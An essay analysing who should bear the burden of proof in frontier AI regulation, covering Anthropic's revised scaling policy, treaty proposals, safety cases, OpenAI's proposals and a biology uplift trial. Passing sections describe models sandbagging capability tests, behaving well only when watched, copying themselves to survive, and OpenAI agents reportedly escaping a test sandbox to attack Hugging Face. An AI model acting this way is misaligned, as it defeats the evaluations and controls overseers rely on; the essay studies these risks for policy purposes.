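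It is easier to make developers prove that a model is safe when the consequences of failing to prove it are manageable. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the necessary assessments were more subjective than it would like. So it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, which covered much the same ground as the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required.

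The sabotage report was a sensible response, and probably left little practical difference between the two possible findings. At higher thresholds the difference would have been enormous. Karnofsky wrote that if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of them, it would have had to slow down or pause unilaterally. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, or that its safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. But one would expect such pressure when a company both judges the evidence and bears the consequences of its finding, and the pressure increases with the severity of those consequences.

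### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks after its announcement about Opus 4.6.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Main pledge** | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Recommendations for the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
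| **If Anthropic cannot rule a capability out** | It treats the model as having the capability and upgrades its safeguards | It assesses the risk in a public report, with no general rule about what must follow |
| **If safeguards are not ready** | It may not release or store the model without them, apart from interim measures that make the risk acceptable | It promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors |

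Anthropic's main reason was that one developer cannot control the risk from all developers. If Anthropic stopped and others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave further reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. People at Anthropic understood the next safety levels to require protection against state-backed hackers, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within about two years. He saw no plausible way to build such defences in that time, and so keep the old promise, without pausing, possibly for years, or putting so much into security that the effect would be similar. He added that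 staff facing an impossible target had less urgency than they had shown over ASL-3. They could gamble on long shots, or make small improvements and hope that the deadline never came.

Another reason was what Karnofsky calls the "grey zone". A company may lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before anyone can show that they are dangerous. The original idea assumed that if competition forced a company to continue, it would announce that its work was no longer safe, and governments would then act. Karnofsky now thinks that a company that paused in the grey zone would look alarmist, and its competitors would welcome the opportunity. He had also come to see the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments as a defect in the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis from GovAI, makes the same point: if reaching a threshold has severe consequences for a company, the company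 has an incentive not to declare it, and the public may get a misleading picture of the risk.

These are serious arguments, and the one about incentives seems to me the hardest to answer as long as the company remains the judge.

But the burden of proof also matters most in the grey zone. Years may pass between losing the evidence of safety and gaining evidence of danger, and a company with no duty to stop can keep developing its models throughout.

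Version 3.0 is weaker than a prove-danger rule in one respect, because even strong evidence of danger does not automatically stop development. Anthropic could find that AI systems like its own pose a high risk and still go ahead, arguing partly that its rivals would create most of that risk anyway. It would then have to publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to get governments to act. Both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the directors, would have to approve the report. In the terms of *Schaffer v. Weast*, the company keeps a burden of production but no longer loses automatically if it fails to persuade.

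Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had "a significant lead". The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic would then delay until it matched them.

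Both promises put a burden of proof on the case for delay. Anthropic has no duty to pause until it is convinced about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to judge them. Suppose it has the most capable model but cannot tell whether a rival is three months behind or a year. Under the new policy, that uncertainty removes the duty to delay, whereas the old policy counted uncertainty about Anthropic's own model against continuing. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

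Anthropic recommends something close to a prove-safety rule for the whole industry. It says developers of sufficiently capable models should make "a strong argument" that the models will not lead to catastrophe, and outside bodies should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Karnofsky compares this to how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Anthropic therefore thinks developers should bear the burden of proof, provided that somebody imposes it on all of them.

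### The dispute over broken promises

Critics of if-then commitments suspect that companies will reinterpret the conditions once their models meet them. One way to check is to ask what a careful person would have promised before the evidence came in. In 2020, that person might well have said that developers should pause if a model deceived people or pretended to share its makers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close enough for people to argue about it, and development has generally continued, although OpenAI did pause some training in 2026 after its agents attacked outside systems. On this argument, companies should keep the promise they would have made in 2020 and stay paused until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies adopt them. A model that looks potentially dangerous would be enough to justify the pause, even if it had not definitely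 met the condition.

People in 2020 might have chosen bad conditions. Some early warning signs have turned out to mean less than expected, and a company that could never revise its conditions would sometimes halt unnecessarily. Anthropic gave a similar reason in October 2024 when it downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own. Reaching the threshold would now prompt more testing and faster preparation, because the company no longer thought that those capabilities, at the level it had first considered, required ASL-3 safeguards.

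Outsiders cannot easily tell a correction like that from a convenient retreat. In May 2025, the month it applied ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one added little to the risk. That may be correct, but the company loosened the standard just as it had to meet it. Revisions would be more convincing if they came well before the condition was close to being met, or if someone outside the company had to approve them.

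Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* mostly argued about what Anthropic had originally promised. One critic wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance and that he should hold it to its thresholds. He argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time, and that a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea when the time came.

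Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom the critic had quoted, replied that the critic was using his words for a different argument. He had been telling someone else that he thought the policy was very clear about when Anthropic would pause, not that the company could never change it. He added that the case for these policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation. He now considered that extremely unlikely, and said the new version therefore relied on transparency instead.

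Karnofsky wrote in his defence that his writing had always treated company promises as a route to regulation and had generally mentioned escape clauses. The 2024 paper supports both claims. Another commenter noted that the paper's definition of an if-then commitment says developers will delay "if needed", and thought it odd to read this as "unless others do not delay". But the paper also suggests an escape clause for nearly that situation. Karnofsky also wrote that he had expected fundamental changes to such a new kind of policy, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

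Karnofsky is more convincing than his critic about his own record. The critic has a stronger case against Anthropic, because Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. Using an escape clause would also have required more of Anthropic than revising the policy did, because METR's original wording required a company using the clause to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky thought that in the political climate of 2026 this announcement would have alarmed nobody and taught other companies that they could drop their promises whenever they were inconvenient. He preferred to change the policy openly, before Anthropic needed the clause.

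Another commenter was surprised that so few people had mentioned money. He pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stood to become a billionaire when the company went public, and that Karnofsky had a stake through his marriage. Version 3.0 bars outside reviewers of the risk reports from having any financial interest in Anthropic. Those reviewers may publish their disagreements, but the policy requires a full outside review only when a report both covers models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress and withholds important information from the public. No rule against financial interests applies to the chief executive or the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

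## Proposals that forbid development until safety is shown

Anthropic recommends that every developer of a sufficiently capable model be required to argue that it is safe, but will not follow that rule unilaterally. Miotti and Akash Wasil wanted governments to impose such a rule on everyone. They wrote *Taking control* for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, soon after Anthropic published its first policy. They argued that such policies "reverse the standard burden of proof in high-risk sectors". A company that wants to run a nuclear plant must first show evidence of safety, whereas an AI company with a capability-triggered policy may keep building larger models until auditors have clear evidence that one is already dangerous. They also objected that the tests work only against a full list of dangerous capabilities, which nobody has, and people regularly discover new abilities in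 models that millions already use.

The charge fits the wording of the early policies better than the companies' later conduct, since Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards against dangers they had not confirmed but could not rule out. Miotti and Wasil's complaint about enforcement, that a company could release itself from its own policy whenever it judged a competitor reckless, has held up well. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew its main pledge, largely because of what competitors might do.

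Some supporters of if-then commitments want developers, rather than evaluators, to carry the burden of proof. In a *Science* article, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors recommended such commitments and argued that frontier developers should have to show that their plans keep risks acceptable.

### A treaty with two compute limits

Miotti (2023) drafted treaty articles for this idea in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Models above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and developers of models above a lower "danger threshold" of 10^21 FLOP would have certain duties. *Taking control* has the same two tiers but treats them differently.

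| Size of model | Draft treaty | *Taking control* |
|---|---|---|
| Below the danger threshold | No duties based on compute | No duties |
| Between the thresholds | The developer must show that it follows appropriate regulations and safeguards | The developer must convince a regulator that the risk of extinction is acceptably low |
| Above the moratorium threshold | Nobody may develop, possess or use the model | Only an international laboratory may develop it |

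The middle row matters most for the burden of proof. Under the treaty, a developer could pass its audits, secure its computers and file its risk assessments without anyone having concluded that its model was safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* considers that kind of evidence insufficient on its own, because a safety case has to show that the system is safe enough, not just that the developer followed a process. So the treaty puts a much lighter burden on developers in the middle tier than *Taking control* does.

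The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is very strict. When Miotti and Wasil chose it, it was roughly the compute used to train ChatGPT. Any model that the EU's AI Act presumes to carry systemic risk was trained with at least ten times that much. The article that sets the limit covers possession and use as well as development, and it makes no exception for existing models, so a country that joined would have to withdraw products its citizens use every day.

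The same article bans human-level AI of any size, military or civilian. This ban is harder to apply than the compute limits, because inspectors can measure computing power, but someone has to judge whether a system matches people "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and the draft does not say who. A model under the compute limits would presumably stay legal until a government decided that it was human-level, so this clause would put the burden of proof on governments, although the treaty otherwise starts with a ban.

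Miotti expects the compute limits to fall over time, since better algorithms can produce the same capability with less computing power. The main purpose of the yearly review in Geneva is to lower them. But if the member states cannot agree on new limits, the old ones stay in force while the models allowed under them become more capable, so deadlock would help developers even under this treaty.

### Who could lift the ban

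The treaty commits its members to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would take over responsibility for the thresholds and study how to control very powerful systems. The agency may lift the moratorium if it acquires "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level and superhuman AI. A company could not meet this burden, however good its evidence, because the evidence must show that the agency itself can build and deploy such AI safely. The word "may" also leaves the agency free to keep the moratorium even if it acquires that evidence.

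To gather that evidence, the agency would probably need to work on the forbidden models. The treaty's ban has no express exception for this work, but *Taking control* provides one for MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium. MAGIC would work in closed facilities on an isolated network, and it would be the only project in the world allowed to pursue AGI. This avoids a problem in Barten's treaty, which gives researchers no approved place to work on a halted model. But MAGIC would be judging its own work, and no other laboratory would have comparable models to check its results. It might declare success too early because its researchers wanted to build the next system, or too late because lifting the ban would end its monopoly. Miotti and Wasil would have world leaders share the decision, which helps more with a premature declaration than with a delayed one, because those leaders would depend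 on MAGIC for the evidence.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published a looser version in 2024. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, proposes a general agreement to which countries would add detailed protocols, including one on AI safety. Its ban on unacceptably risky development would, as Scholefield and colleagues summarise it, last until adequate means of safety and control exist. The ban has no fixed number like Miotti's, so somebody must first decide that a risk is unacceptable, and that decision may require evidence of danger. The condition for lifting the ban is also easier to meet on paper. Unlike "compelling evidence", "adequate" does not set a standard of proof, so it leaves open how sure anyone must be that the safety mechanisms work. A developer might even argue that the condition was met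 once a good technique existed somewhere, whether or not the developer used it.

Miotti and Wasil did not expect an approval rule to catch everything. They also wanted governments to build a "kill switch", meaning the legal powers and direct lines to companies and data centres needed to stop a training run or withdraw a model quickly. Officials would practise with drills every few months. In one, the government would contact OpenAI and have ChatGPT taken offline for a few minutes. In a real emergency the government would act on evidence of danger, so the burden of proof would return to the side seeking the halt, but the drills would show how long a halt takes. A treaty that allows development until danger is shown would need the drills even more, because it has no approval step to stop a dangerous model earlier.

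### The evidence a developer would submit

*Taking control* says little about what would count as proof. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard. Regulators would list the risks that concern them and set a maximum probability for each, and the developer would have to use four kinds of evidence to show that its activities stay below every maximum. The paper's examples include 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control over AI and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

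Behavioural evidence comes from what the model does. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice trains a model by giving it feedback, and an expert then checks the results. The model may have learned the task, or it may have learned to give false answers that the novice finds believable.

Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. Wasil and colleagues suggest testing the developer's tools for examining model internals on perhaps a hundred models that give identical answers. An unknown number of these models follow instructions only when they infer that they are being watched, and the developer must identify them by their internal workings. As of 2024, research on model internals had not produced a finding that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

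Developmental evidence concerns the training process. At best, a developer would use a method that guarantees certain properties from the start.

Operational evidence is about the company, which might have to show that its model weights could not be stolen, that it could respond to an emergency, and that its staff take safety seriously. The International Atomic Energy Agency already assesses whether staff at nuclear plants take safety seriously by watching procedures, interviewing workers and examining past decisions. Operational evidence is probably the easiest kind for an AI company to supply today and the least informative about a particular model, so a regulator with nothing better might give it too much weight.

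The scheme sets a strict standard for behaviour that nobody can explain. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, whose rocket seals had eroded on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Feynman thought those flights did not guarantee that the next would be safe unless engineers completely understood the erosion. By the same reasoning, an unexplained result in testing would count against a model even if it had done no harm.

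The numbers are much less settled than the types of evidence. *Taking control* offers nuclear regulation as a model and describes a limit of 0.1% on the chance that a reactor raises cancer risks nearby. Wasil and colleagues explain, in a footnote about a similar limit for reactor accidents, that the 0.1% is a share of other risks people already face, not the probability of an accident. A limit of this sort needs a baseline, such as the risk of biological attack without the model, and experts would argue about that too. Wasil and colleagues' own table of limits does not state whether 1 in 100,000 applies per year, per model or to the whole industry.

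Other supporters of safety cases use very different figures. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe while a model is in use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* uses one in ten million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people, which is 10,000 times stricter for a model in use for a year. Both figures are illustrations, not proposals, but a model with a risk of 1 in 100,000 would be well within the first limit and far over the second.

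Developers may not be able to estimate risk precisely enough to show that it falls below a limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may yield only a very broad range. It recommends setting "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, and erring on the side of safety when data are scarce. Under that approach, a developer whose estimate ranged from well below the limit to well above it would not meet its burden of proof. This would probably be the usual result for a powerful model today.

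### A worked safety case

The developer has to turn its evidence into an argument. A safety case has an objective (usually a limit on risk), arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope (the conditions under which they hold). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise ties safety cases to deployment in a given context. A company that had justified offering a model through its own website would therefore need a new safety case before publishing the weights.

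Suppose that a company must show, among other things, that its model could not copy itself onto other computers and earn enough money to keep running. The simplest approach is to argue that the model is not capable of it. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument, and in their standard form it would go roughly like this:

1. Testers have worked out how a model might survive on its own, and every realistic plan requires it to earn money online.
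2. A model that cannot open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs, cannot carry out any of these plans.
3. This model cannot open an account, even after the company has trained it on examples of people doing so.
4. The training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will not acquire the ability while it is in use.
6. The testers are about as good at finding plans as the model and its users are.

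Only the third step is a plain test result. The evaluators looked for a dangerous ability and did not find it, which might be enough to settle the case under a prove-danger rule. A prove-safety rule requires the company to defend all six steps, and serious doubt about any of them could block the model.

Several of these steps are open to doubt. Clymer and colleagues say that researchers do not understand well when the training in the fourth step works. For instance, a model might be able to open the account by a method that none of the human examples used. The fifth step could fail if users connect the model to new software that makes it more capable. The sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* therefore includes a buffer for a year of such improvements and for some further training, after which the developer must submit a new case.

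Reviewers may also miss whatever the developer left out. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft crashed, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave criticised how safety cases worked and proposed "risk cases", which would focus reviewers on how the system might fail. Clymer and colleagues would have regulators review both a safety case from the developer and a risk case in which independent experts argue that the model is dangerous. They compare this to putting the model on trial. The developer would still bear the burden of persuasion, so the experts would only have to raise a doubt it could not answer, rather than prove that the model is dangerous. Regulators would need to fund the experts well, since the developer can spend a great deal on its own case.

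It is uncertain how much safety cases improve safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* reports that practitioners in other industries mostly consider them effective, that critics think they give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence either way.

### Why inability arguments fail for stronger models

Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as practical now and potentially strong enough to support a safety case by themselves, but give these tests the lowest rating for use with more powerful systems. A model that could do half of the economically valuable mental work in a large country would probably have no trouble opening an account and earning money online. The third step of the argument would then be false, and the company could no longer make an inability argument, even though nobody had shown that the model was likely to escape.

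The argument can fail before that if a sufficiently advanced model deliberately does badly on the test or resists the training meant to reveal what it can do. A company can guard against small errors by showing that its model also fails much easier versions of the task, but this margin shrinks with each stronger model.

Developers would then need other arguments. Clymer and colleagues explain them by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond.

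| Argument | The developer's claim | The robber |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Is an infant |
| Control | The model could do so, but restrictions prevent it | Is in jail |
| Trustworthiness | The model could do so, but reliably behaves as intended | Does not steal |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the model safe | Cannot reach the diamond, according to the head of the security service |

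When Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they could not rule out a capability, they in effect gave up an inability argument. The safeguards they added are part of a control argument, which depends on nobody finding a way around them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment) alone.

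Trustworthiness is harder to establish. A rare input that never appeared in testing might trigger a disastrous response, and millions of users will try more ways to misuse a model than a team of testers can. Clymer and colleagues expect arguments for trustworthiness to need fundamental research advances. Deferring to an AI adviser would not avoid this difficulty, because somebody would first have to make a trustworthiness argument for the adviser.

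### Mathematical proof as the standard

The strictest version of the rule would require a mathematical proof. Wasil and colleagues describe a process in which the developer finds a statement that would be evidence of safety if true, and then proves it. A computer can check a proof that is too long or complicated for a person to follow, so this standard could in principle still work for models that humans no longer understand. David Dalrymple hopes to build systems with proven quantitative bounds on their behaviour. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose that code come with a proof that it meets its specification.

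A proof covers only the statement proved. The most common work of this kind on AI proves that a model's output will not change if someone slightly alters the input. That is useful against some attacks, but it does not show that the original output was safe. To prove that a model will never help anyone make a weapon, a developer would need a mathematical definition of helping, along with assumptions about what users already know and what they might do with an answer. If the definition missed a kind of help, the model could be dangerous even though the proof was valid. A proof about a model's behaviour also would not cover what the model did after someone stole its weights and retrained it.

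With proof, regulators would no longer have to ask how confident the developer was. The disagreement would shift to which statements were worth proving and whether the proof's assumptions matched the world, and regulators would have to decide both.

Requiring formal guarantees of safety would rule out almost every AI system now in use. There were few examples of such guarantees for frontier systems in 2024, and Wasil and colleagues think the standard may require a new way of building AI, perhaps one that costs more or takes longer. They suggest that if researchers found such a method, governments might have to forbid developers from building models above a certain capability in any other way.

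### Whether the rule amounts to a ban

Miotti and Wasil suggest that a company might have to show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions, that it is aware of every fact the model contains, or that breaking the model's safeguards would cost more than $100,000. But they concede that experts do not yet know how to show affirmative safety, so the rule may be a ban in practice, even though its supporters call it a condition.

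Miotti and Wasil accept that a company may not run a dangerous project if it cannot provide evidence of safety. On this view, the lack of a method for showing safety is a fact about the technology, and forbidding the project is the correct response. Similarly, regulators would not license a reactor just because its engineers had found safety too difficult to demonstrate.

The reply is correct but incomplete, and the concession is broader than it needed to be, because developers do know how to argue that a weak model is safe. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it can do so little. A prove-safety rule would therefore allow models until such inability arguments fail, and would stop more capable models until control or trustworthiness arguments became good enough. Inability arguments about biological weapons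 seem to have stopped working for Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-2025. Allowing weaker models makes the rule easier to defend, because it would stop only models whose safety is in real doubt.

Requiring proof of safety would still stop some safe models. A regulator who rejected Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as inadequate proof could have kept the model off the market for more than nine months, perhaps unnecessarily, since the company still had no compelling evidence by then that the risk was high. Whether such a delay is justified depends on how bad the missed danger could have been, and Miotti and Wasil are concerned about extinction.

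A more serious difficulty is that a ban on all work could prevent anyone from meeting the condition for lifting it, because developers learn to control a model partly by working on it. Some environmental bans have outlasted the conditions attached to them, and an AI ban could do the same. Solutions include an international laboratory or permission to study halted models under strict security. Without such an arrangement, it would be more honest to call the rule an unconditional ban.

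The regulator would also be under great pressure to accept a weak case. If rejecting it meant closing down the most valuable part of an industry, the regulator might come to see a thin argument as adequate. Karnofsky felt similar pressure at Anthropic to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues recommend publishing guidelines on how regulators will assess safety cases, and turning those guidelines into firm requirements where possible. This would help most if regulators did it before a company's model was waiting for approval.

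### OpenAI asks for safety cases before training

OpenAI has since recommended part of what Miotti and Wasil asked for. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, proposes that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, which can teach it to cheat or break rules if doing so earns the reward. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

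OpenAI had already kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It had also adopted a small-scale rule requiring proof of safety after an alarm. When its monitoring system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Unlike most of the treaty drafts, this rule specifies who must show what, by when, and what happens if they fail.

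The September guidelines are less exact. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply to reinforcement learning but not to a model's internal use or release. They recommend that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this would block further progress. A developer would then have to stop because its evidence had become unreliable, even if the model had done nothing dangerous.

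Under the process OpenAI described in November, the company would bear the burden of proof but would also judge its own safety cases. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Its decisions "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. No government or outside evaluator has to agree.

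OpenAI's leaders later proposed extending the burden to the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. For the first limit, companies would make a control argument focused on whether people can still monitor what the models do, since OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments might have.

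They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Unlike a compute threshold, it would register a better algorithm that needed no extra computing power. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. Unless that changes, a company could delay its duty to prove safety by reporting that its model had not yet reached the limit.

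## One inconclusive biology trial, judged under both rules

A regulator will sometimes have to rule on a model when the best available study shows neither safety nor danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study, the largest public trial of whether AI models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in building a virus. Under a plausible limit, a prove-safety rule would have halted the models tested, while a prove-danger rule would have left them in use.

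### What the trial found

From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks designed to be safe. The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

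The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and they ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. They included Claude Opus 4, one of the models whose developers had said they could not rule out danger.

The main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show much. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut a beginner's chances by about three quarters or more than doubled them.

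Other results suggest that the models helped a little. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models got through. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. (The two intervals have the same upper end by coincidence.)

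The trial was inconclusive mainly because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The trial was still much better evidence than companies usually have. An earlier trial at Anthropic compared groups of eight to ten people who spent up to two days writing a plan, and Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no such trial for six other developers.

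### The same result under each rule

Suppose a treaty counts a model as unacceptably dangerous if it at least doubles a beginner's chance of success at a typical task ("twofold uplift"). Under a prove-danger rule, evaluators would have to show that the models reach this limit. The trial's 95% interval includes 1, which means no effect, so they could not show with 95% confidence that the models help at all, and the models would stay in use. Under a prove-safety rule, developers would have to show that their models stay below the limit. They could not do so either, because the interval extends to 2.62, and the models would be halted.

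A bigger trial could give a clearer answer. If the models made no difference and about 6.6% of beginners finished the core tasks either way, a trial would need roughly 730 people, nearly five times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate. Under a prove-safety rule, a developer has a reason to pay for the larger trial, because the small trial's inconclusive result keeps its model off the market. Under a prove-danger rule, the developer lacks that reason, because the same result lets it keep the model on the market.

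The two sides could also cite different results from the same trial. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at one of the tasks, against 62.5% of those without. That difference is statistically significant by the usual test, although the researchers did not adjust for comparing the groups on several tasks. Evaluators trying to prove danger would cite it, and the developers would cite the main result. This kind of dispute is more likely if the rule doesn't name the deciding measure beforehand.

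### How the limit and the standard change the verdict

The twofold limit was only an example. The table below covers other limits, using rough probabilities calculated from the interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The calculation assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It gives about an 85% chance that the models help at all, close to the published figure.

| Limit on uplift | Chance that the models exceed it | Prove-safety rule, 95% standard | Prove-danger rule, 95% standard | Either rule, "more likely than not" |
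|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any uplift | 85% | Halt | Continue | Halt |
| 1.5-fold | 41% | Halt | Continue | Continue |
| Twofold | 13% | Halt | Continue | Continue |
| Threefold | 1% | Continue | Continue | Continue |

With a 95% standard, the outcome at any limit up to twofold depends on who bears the burden of proof. If each side only has to show that it is more likely right than wrong, the outcome depends on the limit, regardless of who bears the burden. A developer facing a strict rule that requires it to prove safety could therefore get its model released without changing who bears the burden of proof, by persuading the regulator to raise the limit from twofold to threefold.

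It is hard to say which limit would be right, because uplift in a laboratory is only a stand-in for harm. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median answer was 0.3%, which rose to 0.7% when they imagined a new trial in which 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without.

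The forecasters thought fivefold uplift would roughly double the risk of a major outbreak. Anyone who draws the line at a doubled risk might set the limit near fivefold, and the models of mid-2025 would then pass even under the strict rule. But the forecasters' judgements are a weak basis for a limit, because before the trial the median forecaster expected 27% of the group with models to finish the core tasks, about five times the share that did.

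A ratio can also mislead. Doubling a success rate of one in 1,000 adds far fewer capable people than doubling a rate of one in five, so the limit should probably also refer to the number of people who succeed.

### When a halt is worth its cost

A regulator who had to act on the trial could skip the question of proof and ask which decision does less harm on average. Let *p* be the probability that a model is unacceptably dangerous, *F* the cost of a false halt and *M* the cost of a missed danger. Halting the model risks a false halt, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Allowing it risks a missed danger, with an expected cost of *p* × *M*. The two are equal when

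*p* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

and above that break-even probability a halt is the better choice. If the two mistakes are equally costly, the break-even is 50%. If a missed danger is 99 times as costly, it is 1%.

The formula also shows how bad one mistake must be relative to the other to justify each rule. With a 95% standard, a prove-safety rule has a break-even of 5%, which makes sense if a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false halt. A prove-danger rule has a break-even of 95%, so a false halt would have to be 19 times as bad as a missed danger. Few people would defend that second ratio for engineered viruses. But scientists routinely require 95% confidence before they announce an effect, and a regulator who used the same standard in a prove-danger rule out of habit would adopt that ratio unintentionally.

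Suppose a year's halt would cost $1 billion if the models were acceptably safe, and that if they gave twofold uplift, leaving them in use would add 0.1 percentage points to that year's chance of an outbreak costing $1 trillion. The 0.1 points is a guess, though the forecasters' answers imply 0.4 points for fivefold uplift. The expected cost of a missed danger is then also $1 billion, so the break-even chance of twofold uplift is 50%. The actual chance was only about 13%, so the models should stay in use. But if the outbreak would cost $20 trillion, the expected cost of a missed danger rises to $20 billion and the break-even falls to about 5%, so the same trial would justify a halt.

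The answer also changes if a mistaken halt can end early. Suppose new evidence would end the halt after a month, reducing its cost to about $83 million. In the first version of the example, with the $1 trillion outbreak, the break-even chance of danger falls from 50% to about 8%, so a 13% chance is now enough to justify halting. But this depends on getting the evidence quickly, and the biology trial took a team of four more than a year.

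Release can be reversible too, which limits the harm from a missed danger. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in a post for METR (2026) that a developer that keeps its model's weights private can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. A few months of higher risk may then be tolerable. Once a developer publishes the weights, however, nobody can recall them.

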